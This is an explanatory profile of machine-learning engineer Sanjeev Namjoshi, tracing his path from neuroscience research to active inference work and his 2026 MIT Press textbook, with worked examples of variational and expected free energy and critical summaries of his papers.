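# Sanjeev Namjoshi: from neuroscience to machine-learning engineering at VERSES AI

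## Who Sanjeev Namjoshi is and the theory he works on

Sanjeev V. Namjoshi is a machine-learning engineer who trained as a neuroscientist. He wrote *Fundamentals of Active Inference* (2026), a 644-page MIT Press textbook for engineers. Active inference is a theory of perception and action begun by Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and it is also a method for building artificial agents. In *Active Inference* (2022), Parr, Pezzulo and Friston treat perception, planning and action as probabilistic inference. On this view, an animal constantly estimates the hidden causes of what it senses, and the same estimation produces its movements.

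Active inference began in neuroscience, but the people best placed to turn it into working software are mostly engineers. Namjoshi has worked in both fields. He studied yeast genetics and then the molecular biology of neurons, left academia for industry, and built software for hospitals and businesses before joining VERSES AI, which develops software based on active inference. He called this route "very meandering" in a podcast interview with Ron Green, *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024).

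### The career in outline

Namjoshi's website gives the months for a sabbatical in 2023 and for his start at VERSES AI, but leaves most of his other jobs undated. No source gives the year of his doctorate, though he probably received it in 2017 or 2018. In February 2017, *Screening the Molecular Framework Underlying Local Dendritic mRNA Translation* (Namjoshi and Raab-Graham, 2017) still listed the University of Texas at Austin as an affiliation, and Namjoshi says he was in his first postdoctoral post in 2018.

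| Date | Stage | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Year unknown, probably 2017 or 2018 | Doctorate in neuroscience, University of Texas at Austin | Yeast genetics, then proteins and RNA in neurons |
| In post in 2018; start and end unknown | First postdoctoral post, Ken Kishida's laboratory, Wake Forest | Computational models of human decisions |
| Dates unknown | Second postdoctoral post, Wei Zhang's laboratory | Detecting brain cancer in MRI scans |
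| Dates and order unknown | Data scientist at Yonder (formerly New Knowledge), Hypergiant and Hookbang | At Hypergiant, a logistics simulator |
| Dates unknown | Senior machine-learning engineer, KUNGFU.AI | Predicting breast-cancer risk |
| January to July 2023 | Sabbatical | Full-time work on the textbook |
| December 2023; end unknown | Machine-learning engineer, VERSES AI | Joined a developer of active inference software |
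| 17 March 2026 | *Fundamentals of Active Inference* published | Textbook for engineers |
| By August 2026; start unknown | Machine-learning engineer, Noumenal Labs | Joined a robotics company |

It is unclear when Namjoshi moved from VERSES to Noumenal Labs. The author biography that accompanied the book in March 2026 still lists him at VERSES, but an interviewer's undated notes, *Sanjeev Namjoshi Questions Notes*, online by August 2026, list him at Noumenal Labs. The company applies active inference to robots, according to Austin Startups' *Noumenal Labs*.

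### An agent that feels wet

In the long interview Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024), Namjoshi introduces the theory with an agent that cannot see the weather. The agent's environment is either rainy or not, and it produces a sensation of wet or not wet. The agent has to work out the weather from that sensation. He estimates that an agent this simple needs about ten lines of code.

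The agent also needs a prior, which is its belief about the weather before any evidence comes in, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each sensation in each kind of weather. Their product is a joint distribution over observations and hidden states, p(o, s), and is the agent's **generative model**. It is called generative because it can generate a prediction, such as wetness if it is raining. Perception works in the other direction, inferring rain from wetness.

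Namjoshi describes this example without numbers, but a few make it easier to follow. Suppose it rains 30 per cent of the time, and the agent feels wet with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't (perhaps because of a sprinkler). The probability of rain and wetness together is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of wetness without rain is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the total probability of wetness is 0.34. When the agent feels wet, the probability it assigns to rain therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

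The negative logarithm of 0.34, −ln 0.34, is the **surprise** of the observation, about 1.08 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Surprise is a quantity from information theory, and Namjoshi warns against reading too much psychology into it. It depends on the model as much as on the event. If the agent has a rainforest prior, with rain 90 per cent of the time, the same wetness has a surprise of only 0.20 nats. A model that keeps surprise low over many observations is predicting its surroundings well.

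So far this is ordinary Bayesian inference, done exactly, and with two kinds of weather nobody needs anything cleverer. The trouble is the sum that produced 0.34, because it runs over every possible hidden state. A model with forty yes-or-no unknowns already has about a trillion combinations. Machine learning has a standard way round this, called variational inference: propose an approximate belief, q(s), and adjust it until it is as close to the true answer as it can get. The quantity to lower during the adjustment is **variational free energy**:

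F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here E_q means an average over the hidden states, weighted by the agent's current belief q. The formula contains the belief and the generative model, both of which the agent has, and it does not contain the troublesome sum. For the wet agent it gives these values:

| Belief that it is raining | Variational free energy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 (the prior, unchanged) | 1.64 |
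| 0.50 | 1.29 |
| 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 0.79 (the exact answer) | 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 1.12 |

An agent that starts from a 50/50 guess and keeps adjusting it to lower F will stop at 0.79, since going on to 0.90 would raise F again. F equals the surprise, 1.08, at that point and is higher everywhere else. The excess (0.21 for the 50/50 guess) measures how far the belief is from the right one. Variational free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise, a result that follows from Jensen's inequality and that Namjoshi proves in the book's fourth chapter. Lowering F improves the belief and also gives an estimate of the surprise, which the agent could not have computed directly.

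The method also works for unknowns other than the weather. If the agent did not know how often rain makes it wet, it could estimate that probability by lowering F too, which is why Namjoshi describes variational free energy as a sort of universal loss function. He also asks newcomers to forget the physics they may have learned. The name resembles the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics, and the two are historically connected, but an engineer can treat F simply as a loss function.

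### Getting out of the rain

Once the agent believes with probability 0.79 that it is raining, F is as low as this observation allows, and revising the belief further will not help. Perception has fitted the agent's model to the world, but the agent is still wet. It can also act to make the world fit the model, in this case by moving, which changes its next observation. In the conversation with Green, Namjoshi uses hunger as an everyday example. The brain predicts that blood glucose will stay within a certain range, and when the level drops, eating brings it back into that range.

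"Prediction" here means something closer to a thermostat's set point. A hungry animal continues to predict normal glucose despite plenty of evidence that its glucose is low. The theory calls such fixed expectations **prior preferences**. These are the observations or states that an agent is built, or learns, to expect and therefore seeks. They play the role of reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. Evolution supplies many of an animal's prior preferences, while the designer usually supplies those of an artificial agent.

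This leaves an obvious puzzle. If agents avoid surprise, why does anyone explore? Namjoshi raises it against himself, citing magic tricks and his own taste for very noisy heavy metal. His answer is that an agent which plans ahead may accept some uncertainty now in order to know its surroundings better later. Variational free energy cannot capture this, because it scores beliefs about observations that have already arrived. For comparing plans, active inference uses **expected free energy**, and in its common form this has two parts:

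G(plan) = −E[ln p(o | preferences)] − E[information gained about s]

A lower score means a better plan. The first part raises the score of plans that lead to observations the agent does not prefer. The second part, the **epistemic value**, lowers a plan's score according to how much the agent can expect to learn by carrying it out.

The agent is now under an awning, still 79 per cent sure of rain. It can stay, where it will certainly keep dry and learn nothing, or push through a dripping hedge to a spot with a view of the sky, where it will certainly get wet and find out whether it is raining. Finding out would remove all the uncertainty left in its belief, which is 0.51 nats. The agent picks the option with the lower score. If it strongly prefers to be dry, with a preference distribution of 0.9 for dry and 0.1 for wet, and has no preferences about the sky, staying scores 0.11 and the hedge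 scores 2.30 − 0.51 = 1.79, so it stays. With a weaker preference of 0.6 against 0.4, staying scores 0.51 and the hedge scores 0.92 − 0.51 = 0.41, so it goes to look. Once it has looked, it would learn nothing from a second trip, and only the preference for dryness counts.

Namjoshi sees this as the main difference from reinforcement learning, where designers often add a tunable "temperature" to make a program try new things. In active inference, he told Machine Learning Street Talk, exploration comes from the equation itself. His interviewer pointed out that reinforcement learning agents explore too, and that the researcher Jeff Beck had found active inference fairly close to one existing kind of reinforcement learning. The awning example suggests that designers still have a choice to make, even without a temperature to set. Whether the agent stayed or looked depended entirely on how strongly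 it preferred to stay dry, and somebody had to choose that strength or design a way for the agent to learn it. The equation puts curiosity and preference on one scale, in nats, and makes curiosity fade as the agent learns, but it doesn't determine how strong the preference should be.

### One principle, two domains

A much broader claim, the **free energy principle**, underlies the example of the agent and its weather. It starts from the observation that things that last tend to stay within a small set of states. A human body, for example, stays within a narrow range of temperatures. According to the principle, anything that lasts in this way behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy. Namjoshi concedes that this is somewhat tautological, since anything that didn't behave this way would no longer exist to be described.

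He illustrates the point with an example from Terrence Deacon. Four chemicals turn into one another in a ring, inside a wall that some of them help to form. When the wall starts to break down, raw materials leak in from outside and the system repairs the wall. Nothing in the ring has a purpose, and chemistry alone accounts for its survival. The free energy principle then takes the boundary as given and describes what the persisting system does.

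That modesty affects how much the principle can explain. According to New Books Network's summary, Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) argues that the framework is inadequate for explaining living organisms. Namjoshi himself told Green that the picture of the brain as a prediction engine is one of many views in neuroscience and is not completely accepted. Neither point affects the arithmetic of the wet agent, because an engineer can lower F to infer rain from wetness without taking a position on what life is.

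Namjoshi describes the free energy principle as "an underlying principle applied in two different domains". Active inference applies it to brains and animal behaviour, and by extension to artificial agents that perceive and act. Bayesian mechanics applies it to any physical system that remains statistically distinct from its surroundings. The layer separating the two, called a Markov blanket, consists of the states through which the surroundings affect the system and the states through which the system affects its surroundings. He says researchers are still working out how leaky the blanket can be before the principle stops applying.

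Namjoshi says that papers from around 2006 presented active inference and the free energy principle more or less together, that the two gradually separated from about 2010, and that Bayesian mechanics got its name around 2018. His own use of the terms also varies a little. Elsewhere in the same interview he calls active inference a very special case of Bayesian mechanics, which would make it part of that field rather than a separate one. The two descriptions are compatible if one thinks of a brain as a physical system like any other, but with unusually elaborate ways of sensing and acting.

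Active inference is much further along than Bayesian mechanics, though. Namjoshi considers the core of active inference fairly settled and sees most of the remaining work as extending it and making it run on larger problems. He calls Bayesian mechanics, the subject of his planned second book, very theoretical, a proposal for a new branch of physics that most physicists have not heard of. He hopes it will one day help model the weather, epilepsy and earthquakes, but expects that to take some time.

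## Laboratory research and first machine-learning jobs

Namjoshi began his graduate research on yeast in Scott Stevens's laboratory, where he studied the functions of proteins in the spliceosome. The spliceosome cuts the stretches that don't code for protein out of a gene's RNA copy and joins up the rest. He told Ron Green in *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* that he spent three years on yeast genetics, although he already wanted to work on deeper questions about human nature. Namjoshi credits the Stevens laboratory with his background in experimental molecular biology.

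He then switched to neuroscience and joined Kimberly Raab-Graham's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. He still studied RNA and proteins, now in neurons, and the experiments produced lists of hundreds of molecules, too long to sort without a computer. There he added data analysis to his laboratory skills.

### Proteins at the synapse

His early work with Raab-Graham was on mTORC1, a protein complex that helps control how much new protein a cell makes. Biologists generally think it increases protein production, but a few studies had found that suppressing it could also start the production of certain proteins in neurons. In *Analysis of Proteins That Rapidly Change Upon Mechanistic/Mammalian Target of Rapamycin Complex* (2016), Niere, Namjoshi and colleagues looked for the proteins that change in a living brain when mTORC1 activity drops.

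The researchers used three pairs of rat brothers. One rat in each pair received rapamycin, a drug that inhibits mTORC1, and the other received only the solvent. An hour later the researchers took tissue from the cortex and measured its proteins by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. Rapamycin had halved mTORC1 activity. The tissue as a whole had changed little, but about three-quarters of the proteins had changed in the postsynaptic density, the packed layer on the receiving side of a synapse. Of the 401 proteins the team could compare there, 210 rose and 191 fell. Another 50 disappeared and 39 appeared. If mTORC1 simply increased protein production, inhibiting it would have lowered the levels of most of these proteins.

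Namjoshi was the second of eight authors. He ran experiments with Farr Niere and did the bioinformatics that narrowed the long list of proteins to a specific candidate. Epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and autism can all involve overactive mTORC1, but no protein in the rat data was on the published lists for all three. The team therefore pooled 102 proteins associated with the three disorders, added the proteins known to interact with them, and looked for the best-connected proteins in the resulting network. One of these was PARK7, already linked to Parkinson's disease. It did not stand out when the team repeated the analysis with 102 random neuronal proteins.

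A protein with many recorded interactions is only a lead, since heavily studied proteins have more interactions on record. Niere and colleagues then tested PARK7 in the laboratory. Rapamycin cut PARK7 in the postsynaptic density by about 75 per cent. In mouse neurons without the gene *Tsc1*, which normally restrains mTORC1, PARK7 rose to nearly twice its usual level in the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. PARK7 levels therefore followed mTORC1 activity in two species. This is better evidence than the long list of changed proteins, which came from three rats per group, but it doesn't show that PARK7 causes any of the three disorders.

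The second main project concerned FMRP, a protein that attaches to messenger RNAs and usually stops the cell from translating them into protein. Mutations that disable its gene cause fragile X syndrome, the leading single-gene cause of autism. In *Role of FMRP in rapid antidepressant effects and synapse regulation* (2021), Heaney, Namjoshi and colleagues tested whether rapid antidepressants depend on FMRP. These drugs, of which ketamine is the best known, block a receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate and can relieve depression within hours.

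The team gave an experimental drug of this type, Ro-25-6981, to normal mice and to mice without FMRP, then put them in water and timed how long they stayed immobile, which researchers read as a sign of despair. The drug cut the average time from 170 seconds to 108 in normal mice. In mice without FMRP, the average fell from 191 seconds to 174, which could easily be chance. A test of how often the mice groomed themselves showed the same pattern. Heaney and colleagues conclude that the drug requires FMRP, but the evidence is somewhat too weak to support that. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ, and a direct test found no difference in the drug's effect between these two.

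Namjoshi was second of six authors on this paper, and he describes his FMRP research as finding out which RNAs the protein binds and which it releases. The team used an antibody to pull FMRP out of brain tissue, then sequenced the RNA that came with it. The drug changed how FMRP bound 283 RNAs, and blocking mTORC1 also affected 190 of those. The researchers had expected FMRP to release its RNAs, but it released only about 59 per cent of the 190 and bound the other 41 per cent more tightly. Many of the 190 help neurons signal across synapses.

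The paper also reports a possible treatment, which combines Ro-25-6981 with a drug that blocks one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter GABA. Mice without FMRP were immobile for 42 seconds when given both drugs, compared with 152 seconds when untreated. Each group had nine mice, and the study did not test the combination on people.

### Human choices and brain scans

The FMRP paper lists Wake Forest in North Carolina as every author's affiliation, so Raab-Graham's laboratory had evidently moved there from Austin. Namjoshi's first postdoctoral post was also at Wake Forest, with Ken Kishida, and he took it to improve his computational neuroscience. Volunteers played games inspired by game theory to study social norms, decision-making and conscious experience. Namjoshi helped analyse their behaviour with Bayesian statistics and reinforcement learning.

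Reinforcement learning can describe how people learn as well as train machines. In a simple version, a player keeps an estimate of what each option is worth and, after each result, moves that option's estimate part of the way towards it. If the estimate is 5, the result is 10 and the player moves a fifth of the way, the new estimate is 6. The researcher looks for the fraction that best reproduces the player's choices. Bayesian statistics also gives a range of plausible fractions, which matters when each person has made only a few dozen choices.

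Namjoshi also optimised a statistical model that separates the signals of different neurotransmitters, work he counts among his major contributions in the laboratory. Surgery to implant electrodes for deep-brain stimulation gives researchers a rare chance to record chemical signals inside a living human brain. They use fast-scan cyclic voltammetry, which rapidly raises and lowers the voltage on a tiny probe and measures the current as nearby molecules gain and lose electrons. The model is needed because different neurotransmitters produce overlapping currents. Namjoshi discovered Friston's work while in the same post.

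He took his second postdoctoral post, in Wei Zhang's laboratory, as a deliberate step towards industry. He worked on detecting brain cancer in three-dimensional MRI scans, which introduced him to computer vision, and contributed bioinformatics to a study of a cancer-causing fusion of two genes. The MRI work led to a 2022 paper in the journal *Patterns*, by Lyu, Namjoshi and 18 others, about tumours that have spread to the brain. Doctors need to know which organ such a tumour came from because that affects the treatment. The paper describes a method that predicts the organ from whole-brain scans using a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in modern language models.

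### From what-if questions to breast cancer

Namjoshi then worked as a data scientist at Yonder, Hypergiant and Hookbang. His website describes no project from Yonder or Hookbang. At Hypergiant he led the development of an agent-based logistics simulator, in which many simulated actors each follow simple rules and their interactions produce the overall result. Users could change the starting conditions, rerun the simulation and use the output to forecast how various business measures would respond. During this period he also gave two talks on the history of AI at an Austin meetup in winter 2020.

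Namjoshi led his largest industrial project at KUNGFU.AI, developing software to predict a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. It used more than 30 terabytes of mammography data and patient outcomes from hospitals around the world. The aim was to give radiologists calibrated scores, meaning that about three in a hundred patients given a 3 per cent risk would develop the disease in that time. Calibration requires more than ranking patients correctly, since a model can put them in the right order and still give each one double their true risk. Namjoshi gives no accuracy figures for the software.

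The data sat in several cloud accounts, and legal restrictions on health records meant that his team could not simply copy everything into one place. They turned to federated learning, in which the model travels and the data stays put. Each site trains its own copy of the model and shares only the weights, the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns. The standard way to combine them is an average that gives larger sites more say:

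w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is a weight from site k, n_k is the number of examples at that site and n is the total. If a hospital with 3,000 scans gets 0.4 for a weight and a hospital with 1,000 gets 0.8, the combined value is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. Both hospitals then continue training from 0.5.

The team was using Flower, an open-source package for federated learning, which at the time needed a central server and made every site wait for the slowest. If one site crashed, the training had to start again. *Serverless Federated Learning with flwr-serverless* (2023) describes an extension that removes the need for a central server and for sites to wait for each other. Namjoshi was the first author, with Reese Green, Krishi Sharma and Zhangzhang Si, all of KUNGFU.AI.

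If hospital A needs one hour to go through its data once and hospital B needs three, A would sit idle for two hours out of every three under the old arrangement. With the extension, A finishes its first pass, saves its weights in a shared online folder and checks whether anyone else has left weights there. B hasn't, so A continues training from its own. After three hours B saves its first weights. At its next check, A downloads them, averages them with its own weights on its own machine and resumes training from the result. B does the same with A's latest weights. If B crashes, A continues training.

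The drawback is that some of the weights are old. For example, at the end of its fifth hour, A is still averaging in B's weights from the third. The researchers tested how much this matters on three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles, in which a small language model had to predict the next word or word fragment). They also varied how much the sites' data differed.

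| Test | All data in one place | Sites wait | Sites don't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two sites with similar data | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Digits, two sites with mostly different digits | 98.7% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| Digits, two sites with no digits in common | 98.7% | 89.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs, two sites with similar data | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| Photographs, two sites with mostly different categories | 80.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
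| Photographs, two sites with no categories in common | 80.3% | 47.7% | 50.5% |
| Text, two sites | 27.9% | 26.0% | 25.1% |
| Text, five sites | 27.9% | 22.7% | 22.1% |

Not waiting reduced accuracy only slightly in most of these tests. The overlap in photograph categories between sites mattered far more. When sites shared no categories, both methods scored around 50 per cent, the score a model would get if it always recognised five categories and never recognised the other five. Splitting the data among more sites also lowered accuracy, whether or not they waited.

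The results for similar or mostly different data are probably the relevant ones for a project like the mammography software, since every hospital sees both healthy patients and patients with cancer. But the experiments varied only the mix of labels, while hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients. Namjoshi and colleagues simulated at most five sites, as parallel threads in a program. They report that not waiting was slightly faster but give no timings, so the speed claim is supported mainly by the reasoning about idle machines. They also did not measure how much the shared weights might reveal about the training data.

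"Serverless" here means that no central program does the averaging, though the shared folder still sits on somebody's server. In cloud computing, the word more often refers to short-lived functions that a provider runs on demand, and Barrak (2026) uses it that way for federated learning in *Shard the Gradient, Scale the Model*. A more similar tool, in OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, also builds on Flower and exchanges files through services such as Google Drive.

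### Learning without backpropagation

Outside his job, Namjoshi worked with Roy Clymer, an independent researcher who had developed a model of animal learning. Namjoshi describes their joint paper as a showcase for Clymer's work, so the central idea should be attributed to Clymer. The paper addresses the credit assignment problem, the problem of determining which of an animal's earlier actions deserves credit for a reward.

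Neural networks usually solve their version of this problem by backpropagation. The training program measures the error in the output and works backwards through the network, calculating how much each connection contributed. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, notes that standard deep learning still relies on this method even though it is famously biologically implausible. A real synapse has no obvious way to receive the result of such a calculation.

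Clymer and Namjoshi (2023), in *A Computational Model of Behavioral Adaptation to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem*, use three rules that need only information available at the synapse, plus a general signal of reward or punishment. Suppose a light comes on and a simulated animal turns left shortly afterwards. Under the first rule, the connection between the light and the turn grows stronger by

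ΔN = Δ_max (1 − τ / T_e)

where τ is the delay between the two events, T_e is the longest delay that counts and Δ_max is the largest possible increase. If both Δ_max and T_e are 10, a delay of two steps adds 8 and a delay of nine steps adds only 1. Under the second rule, the increase fades. The third rule, the "fixer", halts the fading if food arrives in time, and what is left becomes the connection's new baseline. If the increase of 8 has faded to 4 when the food comes, the animal keeps the 4. Behaviour that regularly precedes food therefore builds up strength, while coincidences mostly fade away.

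In the simplest test, the researchers rewarded the simulated animal for turning left while a light was on. Four rewards raised the connection's strength from 1 to 83, enough for the light to trigger the turn reliably. When they repeated the test without the fixer, the connection ended at its starting strength. Punishment had the opposite effect, strengthening an inhibitory connection from −1 to −18.

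A maze with four left-or-right choices was harder, because food lay at the end of only one of the 16 possible routes and the first turn had to get credit for a reward three turns later. Once the animal had found the food, it found it again significantly more often with the fixer than without. The three basic rules alone could not produce this result, because an increase of about 100 that halves at every turn shrinks to about 12 by the time the animal reaches the food, too little to make it repeat its first choice. So the researchers let the connections vary randomly between 60 and 80, to stand in for other influences such as fatigue and smells. They call this a kludge, though it may be realistic.

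They also tried to show that changeable synapses could have helped simple animals to evolve. In a simulation of natural selection, they counted the generations needed to evolve a reflex to one particular pattern. But in the printed results, animals with changeable synapses took longer, averaging 123 generations compared with 65 for animals with fixed synapses. They report the difference as significant without discussing its direction. The labels may have been swapped. If they are correct, a plausible explanation is that this version strengthened a connection whenever the neuron fired, with no fading and no fixer, so it would have reinforced mistakes as well as correct responses. A second simulation evolved animals that turned towards small stimuli and away from large ones, but it involved no learning.

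The last experiment used the same handwritten digits as the federated learning tests. The researchers showed the network labelled examples and forced the correct neuron to fire for each one. They scored its detector for the digit 5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.72 after 20 training samples and 0.77 after 100, by which point ordinary neural networks scored close to 1. This experiment did not use the fixer either, so it provides little evidence about learning from reward.

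Clymer and Namjoshi mostly compare their model with versions that lack one of the rules. This is a good way to find out what each rule does, and the light experiment gives clear evidence for the fixer. However, they did not run a standard reinforcement learning program on the same maze, or test the model on anything large enough to show whether it could replace backpropagation. The basic model also leaves out learning to escape or avoid something unpleasant. Clymer and Namjoshi had begun to add this, which took extensive changes to the circuit, but left the results for a later paper.

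## How he came to active inference and wrote a textbook on it

In 2018, during his first postdoc, Namjoshi realised while trying to write a grant application that he wanted to leave academia, and thought he might move into machine learning. Then he found Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013), a paper on how living things might arise from ordinary physics. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that it inspired him even though he didn't understand any of it. In *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, he recalled that the paper brought together all his interests, including biology, mathematics and philosophical questions about human nature.

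### What "Life as we know it" argues

Friston opens by asking, as the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had, how physics and chemistry can account for what happens inside a living organism. Friston answers that something resembling life is almost inevitable wherever things affect only their near neighbours. Two distant things can then influence each other only through whatever lies between them, which forms a Markov blanket.

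The word "blanket" has an exact statistical meaning here. Suppose the liquid around a cell is sometimes acidic. A receptor on the cell's surface switches on with probability 0.8 in acid and 0.2 otherwise. The cell makes a protective protein with probability 0.9 when the receptor is on and 0.1 when it is off. The cell then makes the protein 74 per cent of the time in acid and 26 per cent of the time otherwise, so its inside depends on the outside. But when the receptor is on, the cell makes the protein 90 per cent of the time whether or not the liquid is acidic. The receptor is a blanket because anyone who knows its state learns nothing more about the protein by testing the liquid.

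The receptor, which carries influence inwards, is a sensory state, and the filaments that move the cell are active states. Friston says a candle flame has no Markov blanket because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern almost at once.

He also assumes that the system is ergodic. This means that over a long enough time it spends a stable share of its time in each state, and that share can be read as a probability, p(x). It follows that the system drifts, on average, towards the states it occupies most:

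f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ln p(x)

Here f is the drift, Γ is the strength of the random disturbances, and R adds a circling motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If body temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37 °C and there is no circling, the formula gives a pull back towards 37 °C that is twice as strong at 38 °C as at 37.5 °C.

The system's internal states have no direct access to the outside, but their drift suits the conditions there because the blanket carries traces of those conditions. Friston shows that one can interpret the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside, and their drift as lowering variational free energy. He consistently says that the system will then "appear" to infer what surrounds it and to act to preserve itself.

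To illustrate the argument, Friston simulated a primordial soup of many small subsystems. Each had a position, a motion and an electrochemical state, and affected only those nearby. He looked in the soup for a structure that was ergodic, had a Markov blanket, and appeared to make inferences and maintain itself. An arbitrary example like this can show that such structures are possible, but it is weak evidence that they are almost inevitable. Friston calls the mathematical part a "heuristic proof" and says that a full account of life's origin would also have to cover evolution, DNA and much else.

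It is easy to see why an argument that went from interacting molecules to something like belief appealed to a molecular biologist.

### From notes to a manuscript

He then spent about three years reading. Each paper led him to another field he didn't know, and he couldn't tell where to stop. His neuroscience background gave him something familiar to work from, and he was already learning the technical side for his move into industry.

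Part of the difficulty was that papers on active inference didn't seem to be about the same thing. Namjoshi contrasts a much-cited 2010 Friston paper, full of differential equations, with a 2020 paper by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues whose mathematics looks completely different. He started working out which papers mattered and how their equations fitted together. After a couple of years he realised his notes could become the introduction he had been unable to find.

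He wrote the book mostly outside working hours, except during his sabbatical from January to July 2023, when he worked on nothing else. From the beginning of that year he presented draft chapters at the Active Inference Institute, an organisation for education and research on the theory. Namjoshi says the sessions included code review as well as feedback on the text. By February a group was already reading the draft, according to the institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023). The institute was also running two groups on the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston.

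In February 2024 Namjoshi told Green that the first draft was due in June and that the book might come out early in 2025 if all went well. He had submitted the draft by October 2024, when Machine Learning Street Talk released its interview. MIT Press published the book on 17 March 2026, about eight years after he found Friston's paper.

### How the book builds an agent

The book begins with the relationship between an agent and its environment, before introducing most of the theory's vocabulary. Namjoshi distinguishes the generative model, which belongs to the agent, from the generative process, which is whatever produces the agent's observations. In a simulation, the programmer writes both. The process produces an observation, the agent infers the hidden state and chooses an action, the action changes the process, and the loop repeats. A robot needs only the model, since the real world supplies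 the process. The model can differ from the process, and an agent with a poor model may misinterpret good data.

The tools from statistics and machine learning come next, including variational inference and predictive coding. Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each layer of the cortex predicts the activity of the layer below and receives only the error in return. Active inference adds action to this scheme.

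In a simple example, an agent expects a room to be at 20 °C, its thermometer reads 26, and it trusts both equally. If its estimate starts at 20, the error between the estimate and the reading pushes the estimate up. The estimate stops at 23, where it is three degrees from each number and the two errors balance. If the thermometer's readings had twice the variance of the agent's prior, the estimate would stop at 22. The agent could also turn down the heating until the thermometer read 20.

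This is a continuous model, the kind that Friston and his collaborators mainly developed until about 2013. Its quantities change smoothly, its probability distributions are bell curves, and it uses differential equations. Namjoshi says that these early models treated action much like a reflex and didn't plan ahead.

Researchers who wanted to model planning turned to discrete models, in which the world moves in steps between a limited number of states. Section one's wet agent, 79 per cent sure of rain, is nearly such a model already. If rain continues into the next hour with probability 0.6, and dry weather turns to rain with probability 0.2, the agent's forecast chance of rain in the next hour is 0.79 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 52 per cent, and in the hour after that about 41 per cent. An agent that can act repeats this calculation for each plan and compares the results using expected free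 energy.

Namjoshi thinks most recent work uses discrete models largely because they need only sums and matrix multiplication, whereas continuous models need integrals. He sees no fundamental obstacle to planning in continuous models. The book covers both kinds, then devotes its third part to extensions, applications and the history of the ideas.

### A book for engineers

Namjoshi told Green that newcomers wrongly think active inference is extremely complicated. He partly blames its breadth, since an explanation that draws on many fields is hard to follow. Without the biology, he says, it is a fairly simple mechanism that any machine-learning engineer would recognise. So he wrote the textbook for engineers and left out most of the neurobiology.

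The publisher says Namjoshi's book has a conversational style "free of proofs, lemmas, and theorems", with worked examples, simulations and 237 illustrations. The fourth chapter does prove the bound on surprise, but the proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the publisher probably means that the book avoids the formal layout of a mathematics text.

To keep his first book simple, Namjoshi also left out Markov blankets, the central concept of the paper that drew him to the field. An engineer loses little by this, because whoever writes the program draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. In the rain example, the weather is an external state, wetness is sensory, the agent's belief is internal and its movement is active. Someone studying a chemical soup has to find the boundary first, and Namjoshi saved that problem for his second book.

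The earlier textbook, by Parr and colleagues, focuses more on the brain. It introduces the theory both conceptually and formally, then uses it to model perception, attention, memory and planning. *Book review* (2026) lists cognitive dissonance, placebo effects and a form of psychotherapy among the book's topics. Namjoshi praises the book for treating continuous and discrete models in separate chapters. His own is probably better for readers who want to write the code, since it teaches the underlying statistics and machine learning first. But Parr and colleagues' book is open access, whereas a German bookseller lists Namjoshi's e-book at €191.99, which is expensive for a book meant to widen the theory's readership.

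There appear to be no independent reviews of Namjoshi's book yet. Penguin Random House prints an endorsement from Friston, who calls it "a remarkable book" and "an encyclopedic resource", but he founded the theory and is chief scientist at VERSES AI, where Namjoshi worked. A reading group on the book is better evidence of interest. The Active Inference Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that the group first met on 21 April, and it was still meeting weekly two months later, according to the institute's *June 2026 Newsletter* (2026). This shows that people are using the book, though the institute helped to develop it and so is not neutral.

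### Can the free energy principle be wrong?

A common objection to the free energy principle is that no observation could show it to be false. In the body-temperature example, the figure of 37 °C came from observing where the temperature usually stays, so its return to 37 °C can't count as evidence for the formula. If the temperature had hovered around 30 °C, the same formula would have given a pull towards 30 °C.

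The philosopher Mel Andrews responds to this objection in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021) by treating the principle as a mathematical structure. Scientists have something to test only once they turn it into a model by specifying what its variables represent. On this view, demanding that the principle itself be falsifiable is a category error. This protects it from refutation, but no one can learn how brains work from the principle alone.

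Namjoshi takes a similar position. He concedes that the principle has a tautological element, and in the book he calls it a priori, meaning that it is justified by reasoning rather than observation. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that a model is different from the thing it describes, that several models can describe the same thing, and that he judges a model by its usefulness. For practical purposes, he considers it enough that a system behaves as the model predicts, and he doesn't claim to know what the system is "in itself".

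He was less careful in the conversation with Green, where he argued that living things must be minimising variational free energy "because if they weren't, they would be dead". He called this a heuristic argument, but it is close to the one that Friston had set out to replace in 2013 because it was somewhat tautological. Friston argued instead that a system will appear to minimise free energy if it is ergodic and has a Markov blanket. This is an improvement because one can check whether a particular system meets these assumptions. The candle flame doesn't meet them, so the principle doesn't apply to it and the flame isn't a counterexample.

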